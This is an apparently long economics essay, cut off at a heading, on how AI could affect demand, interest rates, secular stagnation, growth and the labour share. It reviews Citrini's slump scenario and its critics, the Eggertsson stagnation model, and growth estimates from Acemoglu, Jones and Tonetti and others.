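Korinek and Stiglitz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, argue that without enough redistribution, workers can lose from better technology even as total output grows. Better technology increases what an economy can produce, so if redistribution were free, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Korinek and Stiglitz also give two reasons why automation might cause unemployment. Workers take time to move to new jobs, and employers may keep wages above the level at which everyone could find work, because better pay makes staff work harder.

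### Where the money goes

Most replies to Citrini accept that AI could disrupt many jobs but dispute what happens to spending afterwards. The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) answered within days in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Its main objection is to "Ghost GDP", Citrini's term for output that the national accounts record but that does not circulate through the economy. Every unit of output that statisticians count has a matching expenditure, such as consumption, investment, government spending or exports, so measured output can't keep rising while total spending collapses.

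This is correct, but it does not rule out a slump, because spending in the national accounts equals actual output, not potential output. In Citrini's scenario, the economy goes into recession in 2027, after which output and spending fall together.

Citrini's example of a firm shows where the money might go. The firm cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. AI suppliers therefore receive half of the $30 million that employees lose, and the firm has the other $15 million left for profits or lower prices. In the story, the largest cloud companies also spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres and other equipment. This spending adds to demand, although some of it goes to Taiwan and South Korea, whose economies flourish.

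In *On that AI "doom loop"*, a note from the research firm Capital Economics, Shearing (2026) argues that Citrini concentrates on the industries AI disrupts and neglects their customers. When an insurer or a travel agency loses revenue because AI does its work more cheaply, customers pay less and have more to spend.

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (Bloch, 2026) turns this into a rival fictional scenario with the same starting point. In it, AI agents cut the cost of tax advice, insurance, legal work and similar services, and the median household's purchasing power rises by 18% in three years although wages grow only modestly. Unemployment peaks at 5.8% in early 2027, then falls to 3.1% as people who lost their jobs use cheap AI to start businesses.

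House sales show why Citrini's fears can be too broad. In Bloch's story, commissions fall by two percentage points on a $420,000 home, which saves the buyer $8,400. Across five million sales a year, buyers save $42 billion and estate agents lose the same amount. Both groups are households, so total spending changes only if one group spends a larger share of the money than the other. A shift from wages to profits is more dangerous because the spending habits of workers and business owners probably differ more.

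Cheaper services help the average household much more than they help someone who loses a good job. The product manager in Citrini's scenario loses 75% of her pay, so prices would have to fall by 75% to leave her as well off, but her mortgage payments would not fall at all.

Bloch's boom would also be hard for a central bank to manage. A standard of living that cost the household $100,000 in 2025 costs $85,000 in 2027, so the prices it pays fall by about 8% a year. If people expected that to continue, the real interest rate would be about 8% even with the central bank's rate at zero. Spending could then keep up with potential output only if r* were about as high. Supply-led deflation on this scale could therefore cause a shortage of demand.

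**Profits.** Citadel Securities concedes that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers, but owners do spend some of it, and firms can invest profits or governments can tax them. How much this helps depends on how much income shifts from workers to owners. In Citrini's story, the shift is 10% of GDP. If workers would have spent 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 40, consumption falls by 5% of GDP. Investment or other spending would have to rise by the same amount to fill the gap. For comparison, Citadel Securities puts spending on AI infrastructure at about 2% of US GDP in early 2026.

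The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because well-paid office workers save more of their income than the average worker. But Shearing accepts that the mechanism is plausible. If a few technology firms earned most of the gains and saved them, demand and income could fall, and unemployment and deflationary pressure could rise. The debate about secular stagnation centers on whether lower interest rates would then persuade others to borrow those savings.

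**Limits on automation.** Citadel Securities also expects AI to spread slowly, because firms have to reorganise and regulators may step in. Slower adoption would give people more time to find new work, which raises η in the layoff model. Rapid automation would increase demand for computing power and raise its price. Firms would keep their staff where computing power cost more than human labour.

More expensive computing would reduce layoffs, but it could make the trap worse for firms. If AI's cost per task doubled to 0.60 in the worked example, each firm would automate 36.5% of its tasks instead of 66.5%, but their joint profit would be highest if each automated 5%. The firms would earn about 0.05 less profit per task than if none had automated, because each layoff would save little and still reduce the sector's sales.

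Shearing cites the pandemic as proof that governments can act on a large scale, and suggests taxing excess profits to pay for public spending. Shah also wants a tax on the gains from AI, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). In Citrini's scenario, politicians are too divided to act, and tax receipts run 12% below forecasts just as more people need help. This is a reason to expect delay, but Citrini acknowledges that the US government can borrow in the meantime.

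Citrini also argues that interest rate cuts can't fix the problem because they don't restore the value of human work. Rate cuts won't bring back the product manager's old salary, but they can still raise total spending by making it cheaper to build houses or invest in firms, and people who lose office jobs may find other work as a result. Citrini's argument is much stronger once interest rates reach the lower bound.

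Citadel Securities overstates what a lasting fall in demand would require. Its conditions are much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, very little new investment and unlimited growth in computing power. Neither the layoff model nor a large shift from wages to profits requires machines to replace nearly all workers. A more modest shock could cause a long slump if interest rates were already near zero and governments did too little.

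### Who gains, and when prices respond

The way people expect the gains to be shared could affect inflation even before productivity improves. Fabio Panetta, governor of the Bank of Italy, described two possible paths in a September 2026 speech in Kyiv, *La sfida dell'innovazione* (Nordqvist, 2026). If AI creates new tasks that suit workers' skills, demand for labour rises and employees share in the gains. Workers who expect this may spend more in advance, which adds to demand before supply has grown. If AI mainly replaces workers, income shifts towards owners of capital. People worried about their jobs may then save more, so productivity gains would lower inflation sooner.

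Panetta did not predict which path would dominate. The second relies on the same precautionary saving that Lane describes.

In 2026, the investment boom is outweighing this kind of caution. In a July speech, *The economic and financial system amidst uncertainty and innovation*, Panetta agreed with Musalem that AI was raising investment and, through share prices, consumption. A week before its reply to Citrini, Citadel Securities warned in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that AI investment, tariffs and lower immigration could push inflation up. The pessimistic models would become more relevant if AI investment slowed while firms kept replacing workers.

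## Secular stagnation and whether AI would end it or bring it back

Lower interest rates can normally make up for weak consumer spending, so a slump caused by AI would last only if rates could not fall far enough. Alvin Hansen, an American economist, raised that possibility in 1938, when US interest rates were near zero and unemployment was still high after almost a decade of depression. He argued that the country faced a permanent shortage of demand, partly because a slowly growing population needed fewer new houses and factories. His prediction failed because war spending ended the Depression and the baby boom reversed the slowdown in population growth.

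Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the idea in 2013. The financial crisis was over, but interest rates in rich countries were still close to zero and output had not returned to its earlier trend. Summers suggested that r* might have become permanently negative. The problem may have begun before the crisis and been hidden by the extra spending from the technology bubble of the late 1990s and the housing bubble of the 2000s. An AI investment boom could hide weak demand in the same way.

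### How a slump can last

Models with a single representative household cannot produce permanent stagnation of this kind, because r* always returns to a level that depends on impatience and growth. *A Model of Secular Stagnation* (Eggertsson, Mehrotra and Robbins, 2017) replaces that household with three generations. Young people borrow, middle-aged people earn and save, and retired people live off their savings. r* is the interest rate at which, with full employment, the middle-aged want to lend exactly as much as the young can borrow.

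In a simple case, only the middle-aged have an income, and they care as much about consumption in retirement as about consumption now. They therefore save half of what is left after they repay their debts, and the natural rate is:

1 + r* = 2(1 + n)D / (Y − D₋₁)

Y is the income of a middle-aged person, and n is the growth in size from one generation to the next. D is the most that lenders let a young person owe, including interest, and D₋₁ is the limit that today's middle-aged people faced when they were young. Slower population growth lowers r* because there are fewer borrowers for each saver.

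Suppose income is 100, the population is constant and the debt limit is 35. A middle-aged person repays 35 and saves half of the remaining 65, or 32.5. The young can borrow all of this and repay 35 if r* is 7.7% over one period of about 20 years, or roughly 0.4% a year.

Now suppose lenders cut the limit to 30 after a financial crisis. Savers still want to lend 32.5, but the young can repay only 30, so r* falls to −7.7%, or about −0.4% a year. A generation later, people who borrowed less when young have 70 left after repaying their debts, so they save 35. r* drops to −14.3%, or about −0.8% a year, and stays there. Paying down debt therefore doesn't end the problem, because people with less debt to repay save more.

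A central bank can still lower the real rate to a negative r* if inflation is high enough. But if r* is −3% and expected inflation is 2%, even a nominal rate of zero leaves the real rate at −2%, which is too high, so spending is too low. Firms cut jobs, inflation falls, and the real rate rises further above r*. In the model, this process stops because workers resist wage cuts, which limits how far inflation can fall. The economy then stays in a slump and does not recover on its own. More flexible wages would make the slump worse, because prices would fall faster. The output gap can close if workers give up looking for jobs, but only because potential output has fallen.

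Secular stagnation does not require deflation. Eggertsson and colleagues fit a version of the model to the US economy of 2015, assuming output was 15% below potential, and inflation in that version was still 1.6%. AI could therefore cause a lasting shortage of demand while prices kept rising slowly.

### Why r* fell

That version has 56 generations, aged 26 to 81. It puts r* in 2015 at −2.2% if output was 15% below potential, and at −1.47% if output was at potential. Fed officials' estimate was higher, at about 0.8% in 2016. The model also accounts for the fall in interest rates since 1970. Its r* drops by 4.02 percentage points between 1970 and 2015, close to the 4.09-point fall in the Fed's actual real rate.

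| Cause | 1970 | 2015 | Effect on r* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth per year | 2.02% | 0.65% | −1.90 |
| Births per woman | 2.8 | 1.9 | −1.84 |
| Life expectancy in years | 70.7 | 78.7 | −1.82 |
| Labour share | 72.4% | 66.0% | −0.52 |
| Relative price of investment goods | 130 | 100 | −0.44 |
| Consumer debt, share of output | 4.2% | 6.3% | +0.13 |
| Government debt, share of GDP | 42% | 118% | +2.11 |

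The effects don't add up exactly to the total because the causes interact. Longer lives lower r* because people save more for retirement, and cheaper equipment lowers it because firms can make the same investment with less money.

Of the factors in the table, AI is most likely to change the slowdown in innovation, which the economist Robert Gordon emphasised. In the model, each extra point of productivity growth raises r* by about 1.4 points, and growth of 2.43% would lift r* from −1.47% to 1%. US labour productivity has grown at about that pace since 2023, so AI could end secular stagnation if it kept growth there, though ageing would still pull r* down.

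Government debt had the opposite effect because it gave savers another place to put their money. Łukasz Rachel and Summers made this argument in 2019 for the industrial countries as a group. They estimated that r* had fallen by at least 3 percentage points over a generation, and that it might have fallen by as much as 7 points since the 1970s if public debt, state pensions and public health insurance had not grown. On this reading, private demand was much weaker than one would infer from interest rates alone.

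Bernanke argued in 2005 that a "global saving glut" was pushing down interest rates in the United States, because China, oil exporters and other countries were saving more than they invested at home. The glut could shrink if those countries changed their policies, so his explanation gives less reason than secular stagnation does to expect permanently low rates.

Bernanke also doubted that r* could stay negative for long. He cited the economist Paul Samuelson's argument that if people expected the real rate to be negative forever, it would be profitable to level the Rocky Mountains just to save the fuel that trains and cars use to climb them. Eggertsson and colleagues reply that investors want compensation for risk, and that firms with market power hold back investment to keep prices high. The rate on safe loans can therefore be negative even though investments in factories earn a positive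 return.

Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi attribute the fall in r* more to inequality than to ageing. They found that rich Americans save a much larger share of their income than others of the same age, so r* fell as the rich received more of the national income. This explanation is the most relevant to the fear that AI's gains will go to owners of capital.

The table probably understates that danger. It shows only a small effect from the lower labour share, but the model distributes profits in proportion to wages. A shift from wages to profits therefore doesn't move income to people who save more. Eggertsson and colleagues acknowledge that they left rising inequality out of their estimates.

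### What changed after 2021

The return of inflation in 2021 seemed to refute secular stagnation. Governments had borrowed heavily to support incomes during the pandemic, and disrupted supply chains and expensive energy also pushed up prices. US consumer prices rose by about 9% in the year to June 2022, and the Fed raised its rate from near zero to more than 5% by mid-2023.

This showed that rich countries could escape weak demand, which the theory had always allowed. In the model of Eggertsson and colleagues, enough government borrowing raises r* and ends the slump. The theory is harder to reconcile with interest rates that stayed well above zero after the emergency spending ended. Summers came to doubt that the old conditions would return. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, disagreed with him in a 2023 debate, arguing that the causes of the long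 decline in rates had not gone away.

Fed officials have since raised their estimates. In 2023, their median forecast for the long-run policy rate was 2.5%, which implies an r* of 0.5% once inflation is at 2%. By the end of 2025 the forecast was 3%, implying an r* of 1%.

Conditions in late 2026 suggest r* may be higher for now. The Fed's rate is just under 4%, so if people expect inflation of 3%, the real rate is a little below 1%. Inflation is rising anyway, as it would if r* were above the real rate. But energy prices are also pushing inflation up, so this is weak evidence. Even an r* of 1% would be low by the standards of 1970, and r* could become negative again if AI investment fell sharply.

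### Could extra supply reduce output?

If interest rates returned to the lower bound, AI could in theory make a slump worse by increasing supply. In *The Paradox of Toil*, Eggertsson (2010) argues that if everybody tries to work more during such a slump, total employment falls. Competition for jobs pushes wages down, and firms cut their prices. People then expect further price cuts, which raises the real interest rate, and the central bank cannot respond by lowering its own rate. Households postpone spending, so firms need fewer workers.

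A productivity gain can have the same effect because it also lowers firms' costs. Suppose the central bank's rate is zero and expected inflation is 1%, so the real rate is −1%. If lower costs reduce expected inflation to zero, the real rate rises to 0%. If this lasts a year, spending falls by 1% in the standard model with σ at 1, even though the economy can produce more.

Besides an interest rate of zero, the paradox depends on Eggertsson's assumption that the extra supply disappears when the slump ends, so people don't expect it to make them richer later. If the gain from AI were lasting, people who expected to share in it would spend more now. The paradox is therefore most relevant if people expect AI to lower prices soon but doubt that it will raise their own pay.

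Wieland (2017), in *Are Negative Supply Shocks Expansionary at the Zero Lower Bound?*, tested the reverse of the paradox. If extra supply reduces output when interest rates are stuck near zero, a loss of supply should raise it. Wieland used Japan's March 2011 earthquake and tsunami as a test because they destroyed buildings and equipment while the Bank of Japan's rate was near zero. In a widely used New Keynesian model, destroying 1% of an economy's capital in these conditions raises output by almost 2%.

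Japan's GDP instead fell by 2% between the last quarter of 2010 and the first quarter of 2011, and consumption fell by 1.8%. Forecasters cut their 2011 growth forecasts by 1.2 percentage points but raised their inflation forecasts by 0.3 points for 2011 and 0.2 points for 2012. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 1.30% to 1.22%. So real interest rates fell, as the theory requires, but spending did not rise.

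The earthquake is an imperfect test, however. It caused power shortages and broke supply chains, so some firms could not produce more even if customers wanted to buy. In the standard model, firms can always meet demand at a higher cost. Wieland therefore also looked at oil supply disruptions, which reduced Japanese output when interest rates were near zero, if anything by more than in normal times.

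Miyamoto, Nguyen and Sergeyev (2026), in *How Oil Shocks Propagate*, reached the opposite conclusion about oil. They identified unexpected supply news from movements in oil futures prices on days when OPEC, the group of oil producers, announced its production plans. Their data cover Japan, Britain and the United States from 1975 to 2019. In normal times, news that raised the oil price by 10% reduced Japanese industrial production by more than 1% after a year, but when the interest rate was at the lower bound, production rose by about 1%. US production fell by up to 0.9% in normal times, but at the lower bound it was nearly 0.8% higher 16 months after the news.

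The two studies probably get different results because they identify oil shocks differently. Miyamoto and colleagues point out that the kind of shock Wieland used barely moves the oil price, so its effects are hard to detect. Their results are good evidence that the central bank's response matters a lot. But they found no similar difference for Canada and the euro area, where interest rates were also nearly constant for a time.

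Earthquakes and oil shocks do not closely resemble AI. Garin, Lester and Sims (2016), in *Are Supply Shocks Contractionary at the ZLB?*, studied US productivity directly, using a measure that corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. They found that productivity gains raised output more at the lower bound than in normal times, which contradicts the paradox, and also lowered inflation more, as the theory predicts. The estimate rests on little data, because the United States had spent only about seven years at the lower bound, but it suggests that AI could lower inflation without reducing output.

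### When weak demand slows innovation

A slump can also prevent the productivity gains that would help end it. In *Stagnation Traps*, Gianluca Benigno and Luca Fornaro describe an economy in which firms innovate to earn future profits. When customers spend little, innovation is less profitable, so firms do less of it and productivity grows slowly. Slow growth lowers r*, which keeps the interest rate at the lower bound and spending weak.

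The same economy could have full employment and fast growth if people expected it. When people are pessimistic about future incomes, they spend less, which reduces innovation and makes incomes turn out as low as they expected. In the model of Eggertsson and colleagues, by contrast, ageing or tight credit can cause a slump even without undue pessimism.

The effect of AI therefore depends partly on whether widespread adoption or a recession comes first. If firms adopt it widely while demand is strong, faster growth raises r* and makes a slump less likely. If a recession comes first, firms may postpone the spending on software, training and reorganisation that they need to benefit from AI. A recession could also speed up the use of AI as a substitute for labour, which Lane warns could lead firms to shed more staff in a downturn. Layoffs could then come before most of the growth.

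### A higher r* now and a lower one later

AI and ageing push the natural rate of interest (r*) in opposite directions. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), better AI makes firms want more capital, which raises the return on it. Longer lives make households save more, which lowers the return. AI's effect on output is largest at the start and then fades, while the effect of longer lives builds slowly and persists.

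This pattern suggests that AI may only interrupt the long decline in r*. But AI's effect fades in the model partly because Yango treats it as a temporary shock rather than a lasting rise in growth. Firms' profits in the model also go to the working generation as a whole, which leaves out the risk that a small group of wealthy savers receives most of the gains.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble*, puts that risk at the centre. In this model, data centres do tasks that workers used to do, and their owners receive the income. Workers spend all their wages. Owners value wealth for its own sake, so they become more willing to save as they get richer. When the economy has settled down, the real interest rate is:

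r = ρ / (1 + θW)

Here ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ (theta) is how strongly they want to hold wealth. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the interest rate is 2%. If the owners' wealth triples, the rate falls to 1%.

The economy can settle in either a low-capital state with little AI or a high-capital state with a lot of it. In the high-capital state, cheap funding from wealthy savers makes the larger stock of capital worth keeping. The economy moves from the first state to the second only if investors overestimate returns for a while, so that high share prices lead firms to build more than they otherwise would. This investment raises interest rates during the boom.

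Share prices eventually fall back as returns disappoint. If firms have built enough capital by then, it stays in use and the interest rate settles at a lower level than before the boom. If the optimism ends too early, investment collapses and the economy returns to its low-capital state. How long the optimism lasts can therefore matter more than how strong it is. Caballero does not estimate how much capital is enough, so we cannot use the model to predict whether the investment of 2026 will reach that level.

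In this model, workers earn more in the high-capital state than in the low-capital one, although their share of income is smaller. But while AI is spreading through the economy, ordinary equipment and AI labour grow at the same rate, which keeps the wage constant, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Growth during that period would therefore benefit few people, even without a slump.

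Caballero's model doesn't show that AI would bring back secular stagnation. Its long-run interest rate falls but never becomes negative, and the model includes neither unemployment nor a lower bound on interest rates. To get from a low rate to a slump, we have to add other forces, such as ageing, a recession or fast deflation.

Those forces could leave the Fed with little room to cut interest rates after the boom. Suppose r* is 1% without AI and, as in the model of Eggertsson and colleagues, an extra percentage point of growth raises it to about 2.4%. When the surge ends, r* returns to 1%. If wealthy owners' saving then lowers it by another point, r* is zero, and with 2% inflation the Fed's normal rate is only 2%. The Fed cut its rate by about 5 points in response to each of the downturns that began in 2001 and 2007. With only 2 points to cut, it could reach the lower bound in an ordinary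 recession, even one that AI did not cause.

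## How much growth AI could bring, and what might hold it back

How much AI raises r*, and for how long, depends on how much growth it brings. Estimates range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to growth so fast that incomes become infinite before 2060. Economists disagree mostly about how quickly machines will take over human tasks and how much the tasks left to people will hold back the rest of the economy. These two factors also determine how fast AI could push prices down.

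### The case for very fast growth

Machines have taken over human work for generations while US growth has stayed near 2% a year. Optimists expect AI to break this pattern because it could do almost any mental task, is cheap to copy, and can help improve itself.

AI can already complete long pieces of work. Researchers measure this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the evaluation organisation METR, found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Another year at that pace would multiply it by ten, to nearly seven working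 weeks.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task, which changed the doubling time by less than 10% but changed the horizons more. Everyday work is also messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. AI is improving fast, but benchmarks probably overstate how much work firms can hand over to it today.

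The price of AI is falling even faster than its abilities are growing. Roodman and Bye's study for the research group Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model reached that score for 0.04 cents a question. Test costs are an imperfect guide to what useful work costs, because firms also pay for retries and for people to check the results.

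Cheap AI could work like a sudden increase in the skilled workforce. An engineer takes decades to raise and train, but a company that has trained one model can run as many copies as it has the computing power for. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

Some of those copies already do AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one of the leading AI companies. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted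 most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### How automation turns into growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the basic arithmetic in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their simplest case, each task keeps a fixed share of spending, and output per person grows at:

growth = g / (1 − a)

Extra output pays for more machines, which produce more output, and this loop is stronger when machines do a larger share of tasks. If total factor productivity (TFP) grows 1% a year, economic growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of tasks and 10% when they do nine-tenths. If machines do every task, growth keeps accelerating as they improve.

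This result depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, ε (epsilon). At zero, tasks come in fixed proportions, like engines and car bodies. At one, spending shares stay fixed, as in the simplest case. Between zero and one, human tasks eventually limit output, and long-run growth from automation is:

growth = q / (1 − ε)

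Here q is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. As machines take over tasks, people have fewer left to do and can do more of each. With ε at 0.3, 2% growth requires machines to take over 1.4% of the remaining tasks a year, and 30% growth requires 21%. Decades of automation at a constant rate can therefore produce steady growth, which accelerates only if automation speeds up.

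Automated research could provide that acceleration. If machines do all research, a simple version of the process is:

growth of technology = c × A^φ

A is the level of technology, c is a constant, and φ (phi) measures whether discoveries make further discoveries easier or harder. If φ is 0.5 and technology starts growing at 2% a year, growth reaches 4% after 50 years and technology becomes infinite after 100 years. No real economy could reach infinite technology, but growth would be extremely fast well before year 100. If φ is negative, ideas get harder to find and growth slows, unless research effort grows fast enough to make up for it.

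### The estimates compared

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of US tasks, but that firms would find it profitable to automate only 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that by a cost saving of just over 14% gives a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) of 0.66% over the decade. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these empirical choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth, about ten times as much.

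Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because they rest on studies of much weaker systems. Brown (2026) reports in *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* that Max Levchin, who runs the payments company Affirm, told the Fed in November 2026 that AI had cut the cost of developing new features by 80%. One executive's figure for one kind of work is weak evidence about the whole economy. Still, an 80% saving on Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks would raise TFP by about 3.7%, and the same saving on all the exposed tasks would raise it by about 16%.

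Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much automation contributed to US growth between 1950 and 2023, then simulate a future in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In their model, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the gain comes only after the switch, as machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

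In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. In a second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

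| Estimate | Method | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Share of tasks times cost saving | Firms automate 4.6% of tasks in ten years | TFP up 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Acemoglu's method with different data | Larger gains from AI | TFP growth up 0.7 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Simulation fitted to US history | Past pattern continues | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
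| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Same simulation | Whole economy improves like computers | Nearly 10% growth by 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Personal forecast | Earlier automation | At least 30% growth by 2040 |

The last row comes from *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti by the blogger Bayesian Investor. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks left to people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or about 1.7% a year. With ε at 0.3, the share would have to fall about twelve times as fast for growth to reach 30%.

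That history is uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". If firms actually automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their fast case starts with growth of 4.2%, while US labour productivity has grown about 2.5% a year since 2023. The economy is not on that path so far, but it could still move onto it.

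### Bottlenecks and cheap abundance

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to what Jones and Tonetti call weak links, tasks that limit output however abundant everything else becomes. Computing is the standard example. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), says an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives one reason: computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

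Suppose tasks worth 10% of all spending become free. If tasks come in fixed proportions, a surplus of the free ones is useless. But the workers and machines that used to do them can join the 90% that do everything else, so total output can rise by a factor of 1/0.9, or 11%. If ε is 0.5, buyers can also use more of the free tasks in place of costly ones. This adds another 11%, for a total of 23%. With f as the share of spending that becomes free, the general formula is:

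new output / old output = (1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (1 − ε))

These are upper limits, because they assume that workers who change jobs are just as productive in the new ones. Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves out job changes and holds the output of the other tasks fixed, so it gives 0% and 11% in the same two cases. The difference is larger when AI does more. If machines took over a third of the economy's work for free and ε were 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth if no displaced workers changed jobs and by 78% if they all did. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on displaced workers finding other work, which a demand shortfall would make harder.

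If displaced workers do find work, growth can still be slow even when demand is sufficient. Spread over ten years, a 23% gain adds about 2 percentage points a year to growth, which then returns to its old rate. Buyers spend the money they save on other things, so actual output keeps up with potential. Unlike in a slump, workers are scarce, and relative prices rise in the sectors that AI cannot improve. Lower interest rates would create jobs in a slump, but here they would mostly raise inflation.

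In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how prices rise in industries where productivity grows slowly, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago. But as productivity grows in other jobs, musicians could earn more by switching to them, so musicians' pay has to rise too, and concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who co-leads a Fed task force on jobs and productivity, expects something similar from AI. According to Brown, Andreessen contrasts fast-changing industries such as technology and media with health care, education and housing, where regulation and limited competition slow progress. "We may just continue to stagnate," he said.

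Meanwhile, the sectors that become cheaper shrink as a share of nominal GDP. Suppose people spend half their money on software and half on care, and want the quantities of each to stay in a fixed ratio. If programmers become ten times as productive and the surplus programmers become carers, output of both rises by 82%, while software falls from 50% of spending to 9%. A second tenfold improvement raises output by only 9% and reduces software to 1% of spending.

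Supply-led deflation fades for the same reason. A 20% fall in software prices takes 10 percentage points off inflation when software is half of spending, but only 0.2 points when it is 1%. In the earlier example, making tasks worth 10% of spending free would lower the average price by 10% if ε is zero and by 19% if ε is 0.5, assuming total money spending did not change. Spread over ten years, that is about 1% or 2% a year, which a central bank with a 2% inflation target could offset by making spending grow faster.

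AI services don't seem to be shrinking in this way yet. Stewart reports that OpenAI's spending on AI for coding is rising fast, even though AI is getting cheaper. This fits the theory, because machines and people can replace each other within a task even when one task can't replace another. So AI's share of spending can grow while AI is taking over human work, then shrink once it has finished.

### Who gains

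Bottlenecks slow growth, but they can protect workers' share of income. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people must always do some essential tasks, almost all income eventually goes to the people who do them. The labour share approaches 100%, while growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. If machines end up doing everything, growth explodes and the labour share falls to zero. If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the labour share stays at about 63%.

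This protection is not guaranteed. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms use data to improve machines, and automation spreads fast enough to raise capital's share of income even when tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh compare possible paths for wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can. In their model, AI automates simple tasks first, then more complex ones. Investment in new machines raises wages by making workers scarcer, while automation lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks.

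If there are always enough complex tasks left, wages can rise forever. If AI can do everything within 20 years, wages rise at first and then collapse. If it takes only five years, the collapse comes much sooner, because investment can't keep up with automation. Output grows quickly in both scenarios where AI can do everything, so wages could fall while the economy is booming.

New kinds of work could prevent that, as in the more hopeful of Panetta's two paths. But *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) summarises research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who warn that innovation aimed too much at replacing people can hold down both wages and productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed set of tasks, so it cannot show how much new tasks would help.

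Competition determines whether sellers or buyers keep the savings from AI. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that AI companies can charge a premium for a new ability only until rivals catch up. Falling prices help firms that buy AI, but those firms' customers benefit only if the firms also face competition. Andreessen sees limited competition in health care and education. If he is right, providers there could keep much of what AI saves them as profit.

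Workers can earn more even if their share of income falls. The average wage is the labour share times output per hour, so if the labour share drops from 60% to 54%, wages still rise as long as output per hour grows by more than 11%. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that further automation is likely to raise wages while lowering the labour share. They estimate that a falling labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that a further fall would raise average wages in all 12 rich countries they studied. For the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share goes with a 2.4% rise in wages.

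These numbers are less solid than the principle, because they depend on the units used to measure capital, which should not affect whether automation helps workers. In the simplest version of their formula, output per hour is proportional to capital per hour raised to the power of capital's share. Suppose each hour of work uses $300 of capital and capital's share rises from 40% to 50%. Measured in dollars, 300^0.4 is 9.8 and 300^0.5 is 17.3, so output rises sharply. Measured in thousands of dollars, 0.3^0.4 is 0.62 and 0.3^0.5 is 0.55, so output falls.

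Autor and Kausik also assume a competitive economy. If market power causes the labour share to fall, they expect wages to fall too. Even if the average wage rises, wages in some sectors may drop, and inequality grows because few people own much capital.

### How soon

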